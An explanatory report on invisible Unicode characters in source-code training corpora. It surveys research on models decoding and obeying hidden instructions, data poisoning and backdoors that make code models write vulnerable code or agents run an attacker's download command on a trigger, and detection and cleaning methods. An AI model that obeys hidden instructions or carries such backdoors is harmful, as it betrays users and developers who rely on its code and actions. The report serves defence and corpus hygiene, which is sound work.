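Many language models use a byte-level tokeniser. Its vocabulary includes a token for each of the 256 possible byte values, plus tokens for longer sequences that are common in the text used to build it. If a character is too rare to have its own token, the tokeniser splits it into smaller pieces, down to single bytes if necessary. It never has to drop a character, because every byte has a token. A zero-width space becomes at most three tokens, one for each of its bytes.

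Li and colleagues tried the same 130 invisible characters on ten tokenisers. Nine produced at least one token for every character, while the tenth, from an older model called T5-small, produced none for six of them. With GPT-4o's tokeniser, 11 of the characters added one token, 13 added two, 42 added three and 64 added four. The researchers also tested 1,376 emoji, which were about as likely as the invisible characters to add exactly one token (21% and 22%).

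These counts don't always show that a model can tell the characters apart. T5-small's tokeniser, which isn't byte-level, added one token for each of the other 124. It may have used the same "unknown character" token for all of them, so the model could detect a character but not distinguish it from the others. A byte-level tokeniser avoids this problem because different characters have different byte sequences.

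The tests also left out variation selectors, the characters that Koi identified in GlassWorm, because Li and colleagues chose only from Unicode's control and format categories. A byte-level tokeniser should treat variation selectors the same way as the characters tested, since it works on bytes of any kind.

Unicode labels most format characters and all variation selectors "default ignorable". According to the Unicode Consortium, this means that a program that doesn't support such a character should display nothing, rather than a box for a missing symbol. A tokeniser doesn't display anything, so the label doesn't cause it to skip the character, despite its name.

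### Why Trojan Source doesn't fool a model in the same way

Bidirectional controls change only how text is displayed (Unicode Consortium, 2026), so a language model, like a compiler, receives a Trojan Source file in its stored order. If an instruction only looks like part of a comment, the model receives it outside the comment.

The exception is a model that works from a screenshot. Its input is the same rearranged display that a person sees, so the trick could work on it too.

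A model that receives the code in the right order may still misunderstand it. The controls add unusual tokens in the middle of comments and strings, which could interfere with the model's processing of the code or lead it to treat the code as suspicious. An early study found that such characters can greatly affect a model's answers.

### Models reading the characters in a prompt

In *What You See Is Not Always What You Get*, Wen, Zhu and Chen (December 2024) tested two versions of GPT-3.5 and one of GPT-4o. They took 300 JavaScript solutions to programming problems and altered them in ways meant to be invisible on screen. They gave each model the altered code with a description of the problem and asked for a yes or no answer on whether the two matched. They always counted "yes" as correct.

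The code was altered in four ways, each at five strengths, so every model answered 1,500 questions for each kind of alteration. All three models answered every question about unaltered code correctly. The table shows how often they were right about altered code.

| Alteration | GPT-3.5, June 2023 | GPT-3.5, January 2024 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordered text | 44% | 33% | 1% |
| Invisible characters | 55% | 58% | 1% |
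| Added letters that backspace characters hide | 34% | 19% | 1% |
| Homoglyphs | 71% | 69% | 1% |

GPT-4o seems to have done much worse than the older models, but its "no" answers may not have been mistakes. Wen and colleagues suspect that it detected the strange characters and rejected the code, though they acknowledge that their experiment can't show why it answered as it did. For the reordered text, "no" was arguably the better answer. The researchers had reversed part of the stored code and used a control character to make it look normal, so the model received scrambled code. In a Trojan Source file, by contrast, the stored code is a valid program.

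The alterations were also heavy. Even the mildest changed about a fifth of the characters that the method could alter, whereas a manipulated file may contain only a few controls. The study shows that models from 2023 and 2024 reacted to these characters, but it is weak evidence of how a current model would judge a lightly manipulated file.

*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) instead tested whether a model will follow an instruction that it can read only by decoding invisible characters. Each of the 30 trivia questions in the test contained a hidden instruction to give a particular wrong answer, so it was easy to tell which text the model had followed. Graves collected 8,308 responses from GPT-5.2, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

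The experiment varied two kinds of help. Some prompts revealed that there was a hidden message, and some of those also explained how to decode it. In half the conditions, the model could write and run Python code.

Without Python or hints, no model followed the hidden instruction more than 1.1% of the time. With Python but no hints, the rate was between 0 and 11%. With both, it reached 98 to 100% for the most susceptible models. Across all conditions with a hidden instruction, being able to run code raised Claude Haiku's rate from 0.8% to 49.2% and GPT-5.2's from 0.1% to 20.6%. GPT-4o-mini's rate hardly changed, going from 0.1% to 1.6%.

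The high rates show that the characters reached these models in a usable form, since a model can't decode characters that were removed from its input. The low rates are harder to interpret, because a model that decoded the instruction and refused it would count the same as one that never detected it. Claude Opus and GPT-5.2 complied less often when the hidden text told them to ignore all previous instructions, which is some evidence of refusal, but Claude Sonnet complied more often.

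The condition without hints or tools is probably the most relevant to a code corpus, because a model can't run a decoding program during training. It is unlikely to work out what a hidden message means from seeing it once, but it can memorise the characters without understanding them.

### Models learning the characters in fine-tuning

Li and colleagues tested memorisation directly in a study that first appeared in October 2025. They wanted to help authors find out whether someone had used their work to fine-tune a model. Fine-tuning is extra training on a smaller dataset after pretraining, the main training on a huge corpus.

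The researchers wrote a mark in invisible characters and split it into a cue and a reply. They inserted both repeatedly into a set of documents, without changing the visible text, and fine-tuned a model on a dataset that included those documents. Then they gave the model a passage containing the cue but not the reply. If the model produced the reply, it had probably been trained on the marked documents.

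The main experiments used two open models, Llama 2 and Mistral, each with about 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The documents were blog posts, poems and news articles. In a typical run, 40 of 1,000 documents contained the mark. The researchers tested five marks on each combination of model and dataset, and detected the mark in 29 of the 30 cases (96.7%). The exception was one mark in the news articles, for which Mistral never produced the reply.

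To check whether a model might produce a reply by chance, they repeated the test with 99 marks that they had never put in any training data. No model produced a matching reply in more than 100,000 attempts. Two models from 2023 had therefore learned specific character sequences that a person looking at the documents would not have seen.

The number of marked documents made a big difference. Llama produced the reply to about 16% of prompts with 30 marked blog posts and 69% with 40. Mistral went from 6% to 28%. The share of marked documents seemed to matter less. When the researchers added unmarked documents, until the marked ones were as little as 0.25% of the data, the rate rose and fell without a clear trend. They think their small datasets may explain some of this variation.

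Li and colleagues also checked whether ordinary data cleaning would remove the characters. They rebuilt the cleaning pipelines of six public text collections, including C4, Dolma, FineWeb and the Pile, and ran a marked sentence through each. Five of these pipelines removed none of the 130 characters, and the Pile's removed seven, including the byte order mark. Some pipelines gave the marked text a lower quality score, which could lead a filter to drop the whole document. All 130 characters also survived when the researchers posted them on GitHub and copied them back.

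This is good evidence that invisible characters can get through cleaning and affect what a model learns, but the test sentence was prose, and the six pipelines don't include The Stack's. The marks also didn't include bidirectional controls, so the experiment doesn't show that models memorise the characters used in Trojan Source.

### Why pretraining may be different

Li and colleagues don't claim that their results apply to pretraining, which is the main use of code corpora. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of additional parameters and leaves the original model unchanged. They think this concentrates the signal from the marks, and that the signal could be weaker in pretraining, where a model learns from far more text.

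The amount of repetition also differs. Each marked blog post contained the mark about 12 times, and Llama was trained on the data three times, so 40 posts exposed it to the mark roughly 1,400 times in a fairly small dataset. A hidden message in one source file might appear once among trillions of tokens. It might appear more often if people had copied the file widely, but deduplication would remove many of those copies.

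Li and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Wei and colleagues for marking pretraining data. It replaces letters with homoglyphs and then tests whether the altered text is unusually predictable to a model. The test requires the probabilities the model assigns to words, which companies don't always provide. When Li and colleagues tried the method on fine-tuned models with 50 different marks in the data, it didn't reliably detect any of them. That was a harder test than the method was designed for, so the result doesn't show that homoglyphs in pretraining data have no effect on models.

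One incident suggests that models can learn to output unusual characters without anyone intending it. In April 2025, the education company Rumi reported that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were putting narrow no-break spaces, which look almost the same as ordinary spaces, in their long answers. Some people thought these were a secret watermark, but according to Nemecek and colleagues, OpenAI said they were a side effect of training. That explanation doesn't identify the training stage or data responsible, so it isn't evidence that the models learned to do this from manipulated files.

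## Could manipulated files change what a code model writes?

Researchers have repeatedly made code models write insecure code by putting poisoned data directly into the training set. No published experiment appears to have tracked manipulated source files from a public repository, through cleaning, to a pretrained code model. The available studies each cover only part of that process, and most concern ordinary text.

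### Learning a flaw or learning a trigger

A manipulated file could affect a code model in two ways. The model might learn insecure code that the file happens to contain, or it might learn to misbehave when its input contains a trigger.

In a Trojan Source file, a login function might return before it checks the password, even though a reviewer sees the check. A model trained on the file receives the code in its stored order, so it learns the same thing it would from a file with the same mistake in plain sight. The invisible characters matter only if they helped the file get past people who would otherwise have fixed or removed it.

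Flawed training code seems to lead to flawed output. *Quality In, Quality Out* (2025) fine-tuned one model on a full dataset and another on the same dataset without its low-quality functions, then had both generate the same 551,000 Python functions. The second model wrote significantly fewer low-quality functions, and its code worked about as often. Code quality covers more than security, though. *Taught by the Flawed* (2025) also warns that filtering out insecure examples could make a model's code less correct or its training data less varied.

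Manipulated files are probably a small part of this problem. Jahanshahi and Mockus found far more files with known vulnerabilities in The Stack v2 than GitHub found suspicious commits in its 2021 scan, although the two searches covered different material.

The characters themselves could matter if the attack uses a trigger, which can be text that the attacker adds to the input or something already there (Hussain, Rabin and colleagues, *A Survey of Trojans in Neural Models of Source Code*, 2023). In *BadNL* (2020), Chen, Salem and colleagues used invisible characters as triggers in models that classify reviews as positive or negative. The attack succeeded at least 99% of the time on three datasets. *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (2021) describes a similar attack with homoglyphs.

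A trigger has to be in the model's input to work, which is a serious obstacle to using rare characters as triggers. A code-completion tool mostly receives what the developer has already written, and developers don't normally type zero-width spaces. A model is also unlikely to learn a trigger by accident, because its training data would have to pair the same pattern with the same behaviour many times.

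### How many poisoned documents does it take?

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that the number of poisoned documents in the training data mattered much more than their percentage. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. That would make large models hard to poison, since developers train them on more text.

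In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model had more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data at random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the standard amount of text, and ran every combination three times, which made 72 models.

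The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a particular trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. They counted an increase of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack.

With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models may learn from fewer examples, which would offset the extra clean data.

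The same pattern appeared in smaller experiments with other behaviours. In one, the researchers resumed training an existing model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In another, they fine-tuned a model to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data in that experiment from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

These results don't show that 250 manipulated files would be enough to poison a code model. Anthropic said it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or for more complex behaviours, "such as backdooring code". The training version of The Stack v3 has about 19 times as many tokens as the largest dataset in the study. The researchers also tested the gibberish attack before post-training, the later training that turns a pretrained model into a useful assistant, and say they did not demonstrate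 a successful end-to-end attack.

The 250 documents in the experiment aren't equivalent to the 151 GitHub repositories that Makari linked to GlassWorm. Every poisoned document paired one trigger with the same kind of response, whereas the GlassWorm files shared a method of hiding a program, which doesn't teach a model how to respond to a user. Counting copies of one file could also overstate how many reach training, since near-deduplication may remove most of them.

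### Harder behaviours need more data

Two studies from autumn 2026 tested actions by AI agents, which are closer to real harm than gibberish is. Both required much more poisoned data.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, 2026) trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks by running commands. The planted behaviour was issuing a command that downloads and runs an attacker's program. The researchers gave each agent 32 attempts at every prompt and counted a prompt as a success if the agent issued the command in any attempt.

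When poisoned text made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, the largest model issued the command on 92.7% of prompts containing an ordinary-looking trigger, a company's name in a file path. The rate was only 10.5% when the trigger was a row of rare but visible Unicode punctuation marks, so a rare string isn't automatically a powerful trigger. The comparison doesn't prove that unusual characters make worse triggers, because the file path was part of the user's request, while the punctuation was in background text attached to an unrelated task.

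The 0.1% is also a lot of text, about half a million documents. The researchers tried smaller amounts with the punctuation trigger, using one training run for each amount.

| Share of pretraining data | Poisoned documents (approximate) | Prompts with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 500,000 | 20.0% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% |

The success rate was slightly higher with 2,500 documents than with 50,000, which Hu and colleagues attribute to chance variation between runs. They never saw the command on the same tasks without the trigger, so even the weakest attack had some effect. But 2,500 documents affected very few prompts here, even though that is ten times the number that reliably produced gibberish. The total amount of training data was the same in all three runs, so it's unclear whether the count or the percentage was responsible.

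For fine-tuning, *SilentCall* (2026) separates the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their percentage. Researchers fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times to make hidden tool calls, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples independently. A run counted as successful if the attack worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, and success became common only at about 1,000 or more. The percentage made little difference, since the attack could fail even when poisoned examples made up almost half the data.

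So the number of manipulated examples seems to matter more than their share of the training data for agents too, at least in fine-tuning, but 250 isn't a universal threshold. The number needed probably depends on what the model has to learn and how much training follows.

### Insecure code on cue

Neither of these agent studies tested a model that writes insecure code for a user. Hu and colleagues leave that case open because a vulnerability has to fit the program around it, while their planted command was always essentially the same.

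Research on this kind of attack dates to at least 2021, when Schuster and colleagues poisoned code-completion models to make them recommend insecure encryption. *TrojanPuzzle* (2023) extended the idea to poisoned text outside the working code, such as documentation.

Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) produced a much larger effect in a modern code model. In *Poison with Style*, they fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model to write vulnerable Python when the code in its prompt followed a particular formatting style. One weakness they tested was failure to check input properly, catalogued as CWE-20. On real code relevant to this weakness, the model wrote vulnerable completions 90.9% of the time when the prompt used that style and 5.8% of the time when it didn't. The original model's rate was 3.4% in both cases.

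The results varied with the task. On a random selection of real programs, the rate for CWE-20 with the trigger fell to 46.8%. For SQL injection, a weakness that lets an attacker interfere with a database, the rate was 35.3% even on relevant programs. The poisoned models also did somewhat worse on standard programming tests. The CWE-20 model's score on one test fell from 85.4% to 80.0%, which a user might not notice.

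The Poison with Style results are strong evidence that a code model can behave normally for most users and insecurely for some, but much weaker evidence about the effect of manipulated files in a public corpus. *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024) distinguishes data poisoning, in which the attacker controls only some training data, from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the training itself. Poison with Style is model poisoning, because the imagined attacker fine-tunes a model and publishes it for others to download. The poisoned data therefore never has to get through a crawler, deduplication or a quality filter. Tran and colleagues also report that fine-tuning on vulnerable open-source code was ineffective in their early experiments, which gives reason to doubt that a random collection of flawed files would produce the same result.

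### From a public page to a trained model

The study that comes closest to testing the whole route looked at comments on web pages. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often text posted by an outsider would end up in a language model's training data. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced existing comments in copies of pages that Common Crawl had collected. They then ran the pages through the open cleaning pipeline for Dolma 3, a large text corpus.

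They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages. The software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those then survived the filters. Multiplying the three gives the chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen page would succeed:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, getting 250 poisoned pages into the corpus would take about 190,000 attempts. Most of the losses during cleaning came from ordinary filters, such as those for language and text quality. Deduplication didn't affect survival. Natural comments survived the filters at a similar rate, 7.2%, so the pipeline wasn't specifically catching the planted ones.

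In a separate test of the effect on models, Graf and colleagues mixed controlled amounts of poisoned text favouring one company over a competitor into the training data of small models. In the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, poisoning 0.1% of the tokens raised the preference for the favoured company from 52.5% to 71.5%. After clean instruction tuning, the preference fell to 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for a model that had never seen the poisoned text.

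Instruction tuning removed more of the effect in larger models, while Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of the effect they studied. The difference could come from the very different behaviours tested. A general preference between two companies competes with everything else the model has learned about them, whereas a rare trigger may hardly appear in the clean data. Neither study tested this explanation, and nobody knows which pattern insecure code would follow.

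The 0.13% estimate doesn't apply to source files. A crawler that downloads a repository normally gets each file whole, without having to separate a comment from the page around it. The filters also differ greatly, and those for The Stack v2 kept about 99% of Python files.

When Graf and colleagues had a language model rewrite poisoned text, the rewriting removed crude attacks such as gibberish but preserved about two thirds of the false claims. They didn't test code, but rewriting a manipulated source file might similarly remove its invisible characters and preserve its flaw.

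### Finding poisoned examples

Developers could also look for poisoned data before training the final model. One widely studied method, spectral signatures, relies on the idea that poisoned examples leave a common trace inside a model. The defender first trains a model on the suspect data and records its internal representation of each example, which is a long list of numbers. The software subtracts the average and finds the direction in which the examples differ most. It gives each example a score:

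score = ((R − R̄) · v)²

Here R is the example's representation, R̄ is the average and v is the direction. A high score means the example lies far from the average along that direction. The defender removes the highest-scoring examples and trains again. Versions for code often use ten or more directions, because poisoned code may differ from clean code in several ways.

Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, tested how much the detection settings matter. They poisoned models that write short descriptions of Python functions, so that a trigger in the code made the model give a fixed, reassuring description. They tested nine scenarios, using three trigger types and poisoning 1%, 5% or 10% of the data. Without a defence, every attack worked 100% of the time.

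Other settings beat the usual ones in six of the nine scenarios. In one, the attack worked every time with the usual settings but only 4.29% of the time with better ones. In another, it worked 99% of the time even with the best settings. No settings were best in every scenario. Using more directions helped when 1% of the data was poisoned, while using fewer tended to work slightly better at higher rates. A defender who doesn't know how much of the data is poisoned therefore doesn't know which settings to choose.

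The method also discards a lot of clean data. Le and colleagues removed 10% or 15% of all examples, even when only 1% were poisoned. Their lowest poisoning rate was thousands of times higher than the 0.00016% in the largest models that Souly and colleagues poisoned. These experiments don't show whether spectral signatures could find so few poisoned examples in a pretraining corpus.

Spectral signatures find it even harder to detect insecure code that has no trigger. In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, Improta (2025) replaced secure Python code with insecure code that did the same job, and left the written descriptions unchanged. The method's best F1 score, which combines the share of poisoned examples it finds with the share of its warnings that are correct, was 0.34 out of 1. This was with 20% of the data poisoned, and the method still missed three quarters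 of the poisoned examples.

Static analysis, which searches code for known security problems without running it, did better. When Improta poisoned 60 of 1,200 examples, the program Semgrep found 35 of them but also flagged 80 clean ones. Its F1 score was 0.40, which rose to 0.70 when 20% of the data was poisoned. Static analysis also doesn't require training a model first. It looks for the insecure code itself, so it addresses the more ordinary danger of a model learning flaws, whether or not someone planted them.

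Later training on clean data can't dependably replace these checks. It gradually weakened the language-switching behaviour that Souly and colleagues planted, but the agents in Hu and colleagues' experiments kept most of their planted behaviour through three stages of clean post-training. Ordinary performance tests didn't reveal the poisoning either, since the poisoned and clean models scored almost the same. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking an agent's commands before they run and limiting what the agent is allowed to do.

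## What checks would find them, and at what cost?

A program can easily find invisible characters because it reads the code points directly, while a reviewer sees only the displayed text. A file that contains only ASCII characters can't contain zero-width characters, variation selectors, bidirectional controls or Cyrillic lookalikes, so a scan can skip it. At one gigabyte per second, a program would read the 15.9 terabytes of The Stack v3's training version in about four and a half hours.

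The hard part is deciding which matches matter. In GitHub's 2021 scan, 98.8% of the matches were harmless, even though the search pattern was narrow. A search for every invisible character would also match correctly spelled Persian and many emoji. A useful check therefore needs rules about where these characters belong.

### What the Unicode Consortium recommends

*Unicode Source Code Handling* (Unicode Technical Standard 55) is the Unicode Consortium's guidance for designers of programming languages, editors and review tools. Its rules for telling acceptable uses of invisible characters from suspicious ones could also work for training data, although the standard isn't about that.

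The Consortium opposes a ban on directional characters partly because it would miss some misleading code. In one of its examples, a loop seems to run from the first letter of the Hebrew alphabet to the last. The file stores the two letters in the opposite order, so the range is empty and the loop never runs. The right-to-left direction of the Hebrew letters causes the confusion without any bidirectional controls in the file.

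How far a control's effect reaches matters more. It is usually harmless inside a single comment or string, but the Consortium suggests a warning if it extends into the neighbouring code. Simple directional marks can also go between the parts of a statement to keep the code readable in an email or an error message. Programmers shouldn't have to type these marks. The Consortium proposes a tool that adds and removes them without changing what the program does, and reports any line it can't fix. A project worried about deception could require every file to go through this tool.

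Zero-width joiners and non-joiners are acceptable wherever spelling requires them, even in variable names. The Persian word for "update" contains a zero-width non-joiner, and without it the letters spell the name Behrooz. The Unicode Consortium recommends accepting the correctly spelled word but warning about a non-joiner that has no effect, such as one in the middle of the English word "Version".

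For homoglyphs, the Consortium advises against highlighting every letter that resembles an ASCII one. People who write in Russian or Greek would get so many false alarms that they would turn the warning off, and they are the most likely to type a letter on the wrong keyboard by accident. A better check compares the names in a program and warns if two different names look the same. This would catch another of the Consortium's examples, a loop that seems to set a whole table to zero but clears only the diagonal, because one variable's name is a Cyrillic letter. But the comparison needs a good list of lookalikes, and Nemecek and colleagues point out that the Consortium's is sparse for Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Indic scripts.

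The Consortium also wants editors to offer a mode that shows invisible characters while keeping their effect on the text. Otherwise, an Arabic sentence that says YouTube belongs to Google can appear to say the opposite. It recommends discreet markers for common characters, such as a thin bar for a non-joiner, and more prominent ones for the rarer controls that reorder stretches of text. Visual Studio Code and Notepad already follow some of these suggestions. Anyone reviewing files flagged by a corpus builder's script would need such a display.

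### Rules that a script can apply

Linters already apply rules of this kind. Astral's *invalid-character-zero-width-space (PLE2515)* documents one from Ruff, a Python linter. The rule flags a zero-width space inside a string and suggests the matching escape sequence, which gives the string the same value but is visible in every editor. Ruff can sometimes make the change automatically.

Astral's example for the rule is the greeting "Dear Sir/Madam" with a zero-width space on either side of the slash. That could be a reasonable way to allow a line break there, so a match doesn't mean anyone has done something wrong. The rule also covers only zero-width spaces, and only in strings.

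In March 2026, Freytag and colleagues proposed a broader set of tests for "misplaced" invisible characters, meaning those that software can't reasonably interpret where they stand. Their criteria include a variation selector with no suitable character before it, a Korean filler character with no Korean letter beside it, and a tag character outside a valid emoji. The same invisible character twice in a row is almost always misplaced too. They wanted criteria that were clear-cut and easy to test, and corpus builders need the same. The criterion for variation selectors should catch nearly all the ones Koi found in GlassWorm, because those were in strings with no visible text.

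Even experts found it hard to agree on such criteria. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Approved Minutes of UTC Meeting 187* (2026), earlier drafts with stronger wording and a broader scope were not agreed on because they raised many problematic edge cases. Mark Davis, who co-wrote the proposal, still wanted a stronger recommendation to make misplaced variation selectors visible. Peter Constable agreed that misplaced invisible characters in general were an important security issue, but thought they were a separate, more complicated one.

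A corpus builder can be less careful than a standards committee. If a rule wrongly rejects a file, the corpus loses one file among billions, whereas a mistake in the Unicode standard could affect how software displays text everywhere.

### What to do with a match

A corpus builder who finds an invisible character or bidirectional control could drop the file, delete the character, replace it with a visible escape sequence, or flag the file for review. The table shows the main drawback of applying each option to every match.

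| Response | Right-to-left languages | Persian and Indic spelling | Emoji | Program behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the file | Loses files that use controls properly | Loses correctly spelled files | Loses many ordinary files | No effect on other files, unless they depend on the lost one |
| Delete the characters | Mixed text may appear in the wrong order | Some words change | Some emoji split or change style | Strings may change |
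| Replace with escapes | The displayed order may mislead | Words become hard to read | Emoji turn partly into code | Same in most strings, unreliable elsewhere |
| Flag for review | Needs someone who reads the language | Needs someone who knows the spelling | Many pointless reviews | No effect until someone acts |

Dropping every file with invisible characters is the simplest option, and a corpus of billions of files would hardly shrink. But most of the lost files would contain text in certain languages, so a model might be trained on very little code with properly spelled Persian comments, for example. The builder could avoid most of these losses by dropping only files with misplaced characters or with controls whose effect extends into the code. Some of those files would still be harmless, such as the test samples that come with security tools.

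Deleting the characters keeps the file but can damage its text. Besides the Persian example, deletion can affect many Indic scripts, which merge neighbouring consonants into a combined shape unless a non-joiner keeps them apart (Unicode Consortium). It can also break up emoji. Without its joiners, one family emoji described by the reference site UnicodeFYI splits into a man, a woman, a girl and a boy.

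Deletion can also break a program. For example, a line of code that removes zero-width spaces from user input may contain the literal character. After the deletion, that line would search for an empty string. The Unicode Consortium advises programming languages not to normalise the contents of strings silently, and deleting characters from them is a bigger change.

Deleting the invisible characters from a Trojan Source file would leave the flaw in the code and remove the clue that could have led someone to it. Rewriting the file with a language model would have the same effect.

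Escape sequences work in ordinary strings, but in comments they are just more text, so a Persian comment would fill up with codes. They can also make right-to-left strings misleading. In the Consortium's example, an Arabic sentence about YouTube and Google displays correctly when the program runs, but with escape sequences in place of the controls, the sentence appears to mean the opposite in the source code. The Consortium considers it more reliable here to keep the original characters and use an editor that can show them. The notation also varies between programming languages, so a script for The Stack v3, which covers 770 of them, would have to recognise strings and choose the right notation in each.

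Manual review does the least damage to the text but takes the most work. If one in 10,000 of the 15.6 billion files with published contents in The Stack v3 needed one minute of review, the work would take 26,000 hours, or about 13 years for one person working full time. The real share could be higher or lower. Nakibly and Babo could read all 1,797 regions of invisible Unicode in their README study because there were so few.

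A mixed approach would cost much less. A script could leave joiners alone where the spelling or an emoji needs them, drop files with clearly misplaced characters, and send only the uncertain cases to a person. The builder of an open corpus could also label the files and let other teams decide whether to use them, as Hugging Face already does for files that seem to be machine-generated. Labeling files for invisible characters would need no reviewers.

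### Removing a file after release

People will discover some manipulated files only after a corpus is public. In the full version of The Stack v3, Hugging Face identifies each file's contents by a hash, the kind used in exact deduplication. Someone with a copy of a known bad file can compute its hash and look up every crawled repository and commit that contained it.

The lookup finds only exact copies. Hugging Face computes the hash from UTF-8 text, so a file in another encoding needs converting first. Text from the training version may also give a different hash, because Hugging Face has replaced personal details in it with placeholders.

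Harmful files have been removed from a published corpus before. BigCode's *Datasets* reports that version 1.2 of The Stack left out some files flagged as malicious, though it describes the removals as "not exhaustive". That version also left out code whose owners had asked for its removal by 9 February 2023.

Removal requests from repository owners don't suit manipulated files very well. BigCode checks that the person making a request owns the repository, but an attacker has no reason to make one, and a researcher who finds the file usually doesn't own the repository. A corpus needs a separate way for outsiders to report malicious files.

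BigCode also requires people who download The Stack to use the most recent permitted version, and it planned to release an update every three months. Removals can therefore affect copies that other teams already have, if those teams follow the rule.

Removing a bad file from the corpus doesn't change models that have already trained on it. A company that kept hashes of its training files could at least find out whether the file was among them, and then test the model for the flaw or trigger. Without such a record, it might not know which models to test.

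### A special check, or insecure code first?

The best argument for a dedicated check is that it takes little work. It needs no trained model, and most of it works the same way in every programming language. A scan for misplaced characters could also catch a new attack, whereas an antivirus signature requires someone to have already found a similar one. None of the published filters for The Stack looks for these characters. Even a scan that found nothing harmful would be useful if the corpus builder published the counts.

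Ordinary insecure code is a much larger known problem. Files with known vulnerabilities in The Stack v2 far outnumber the suspicious commits in GitHub's scan. Experiments also show that models learn from flawed code, while nobody has shown that a manipulated file from a public repository has harmed a model.

A tool that finds insecure code might also catch a flaw that someone hid with invisible characters. But in one of Improta's tests, Semgrep, one such tool, raised more false alarms than correct warnings.

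Insecure code therefore deserves most of the effort, especially the time of reviewers who can judge whether a warning is correct. The character scan needn't wait, though, because it takes a few hours of computing and needs human reviewers only if the builder chooses to investigate the uncertain cases.
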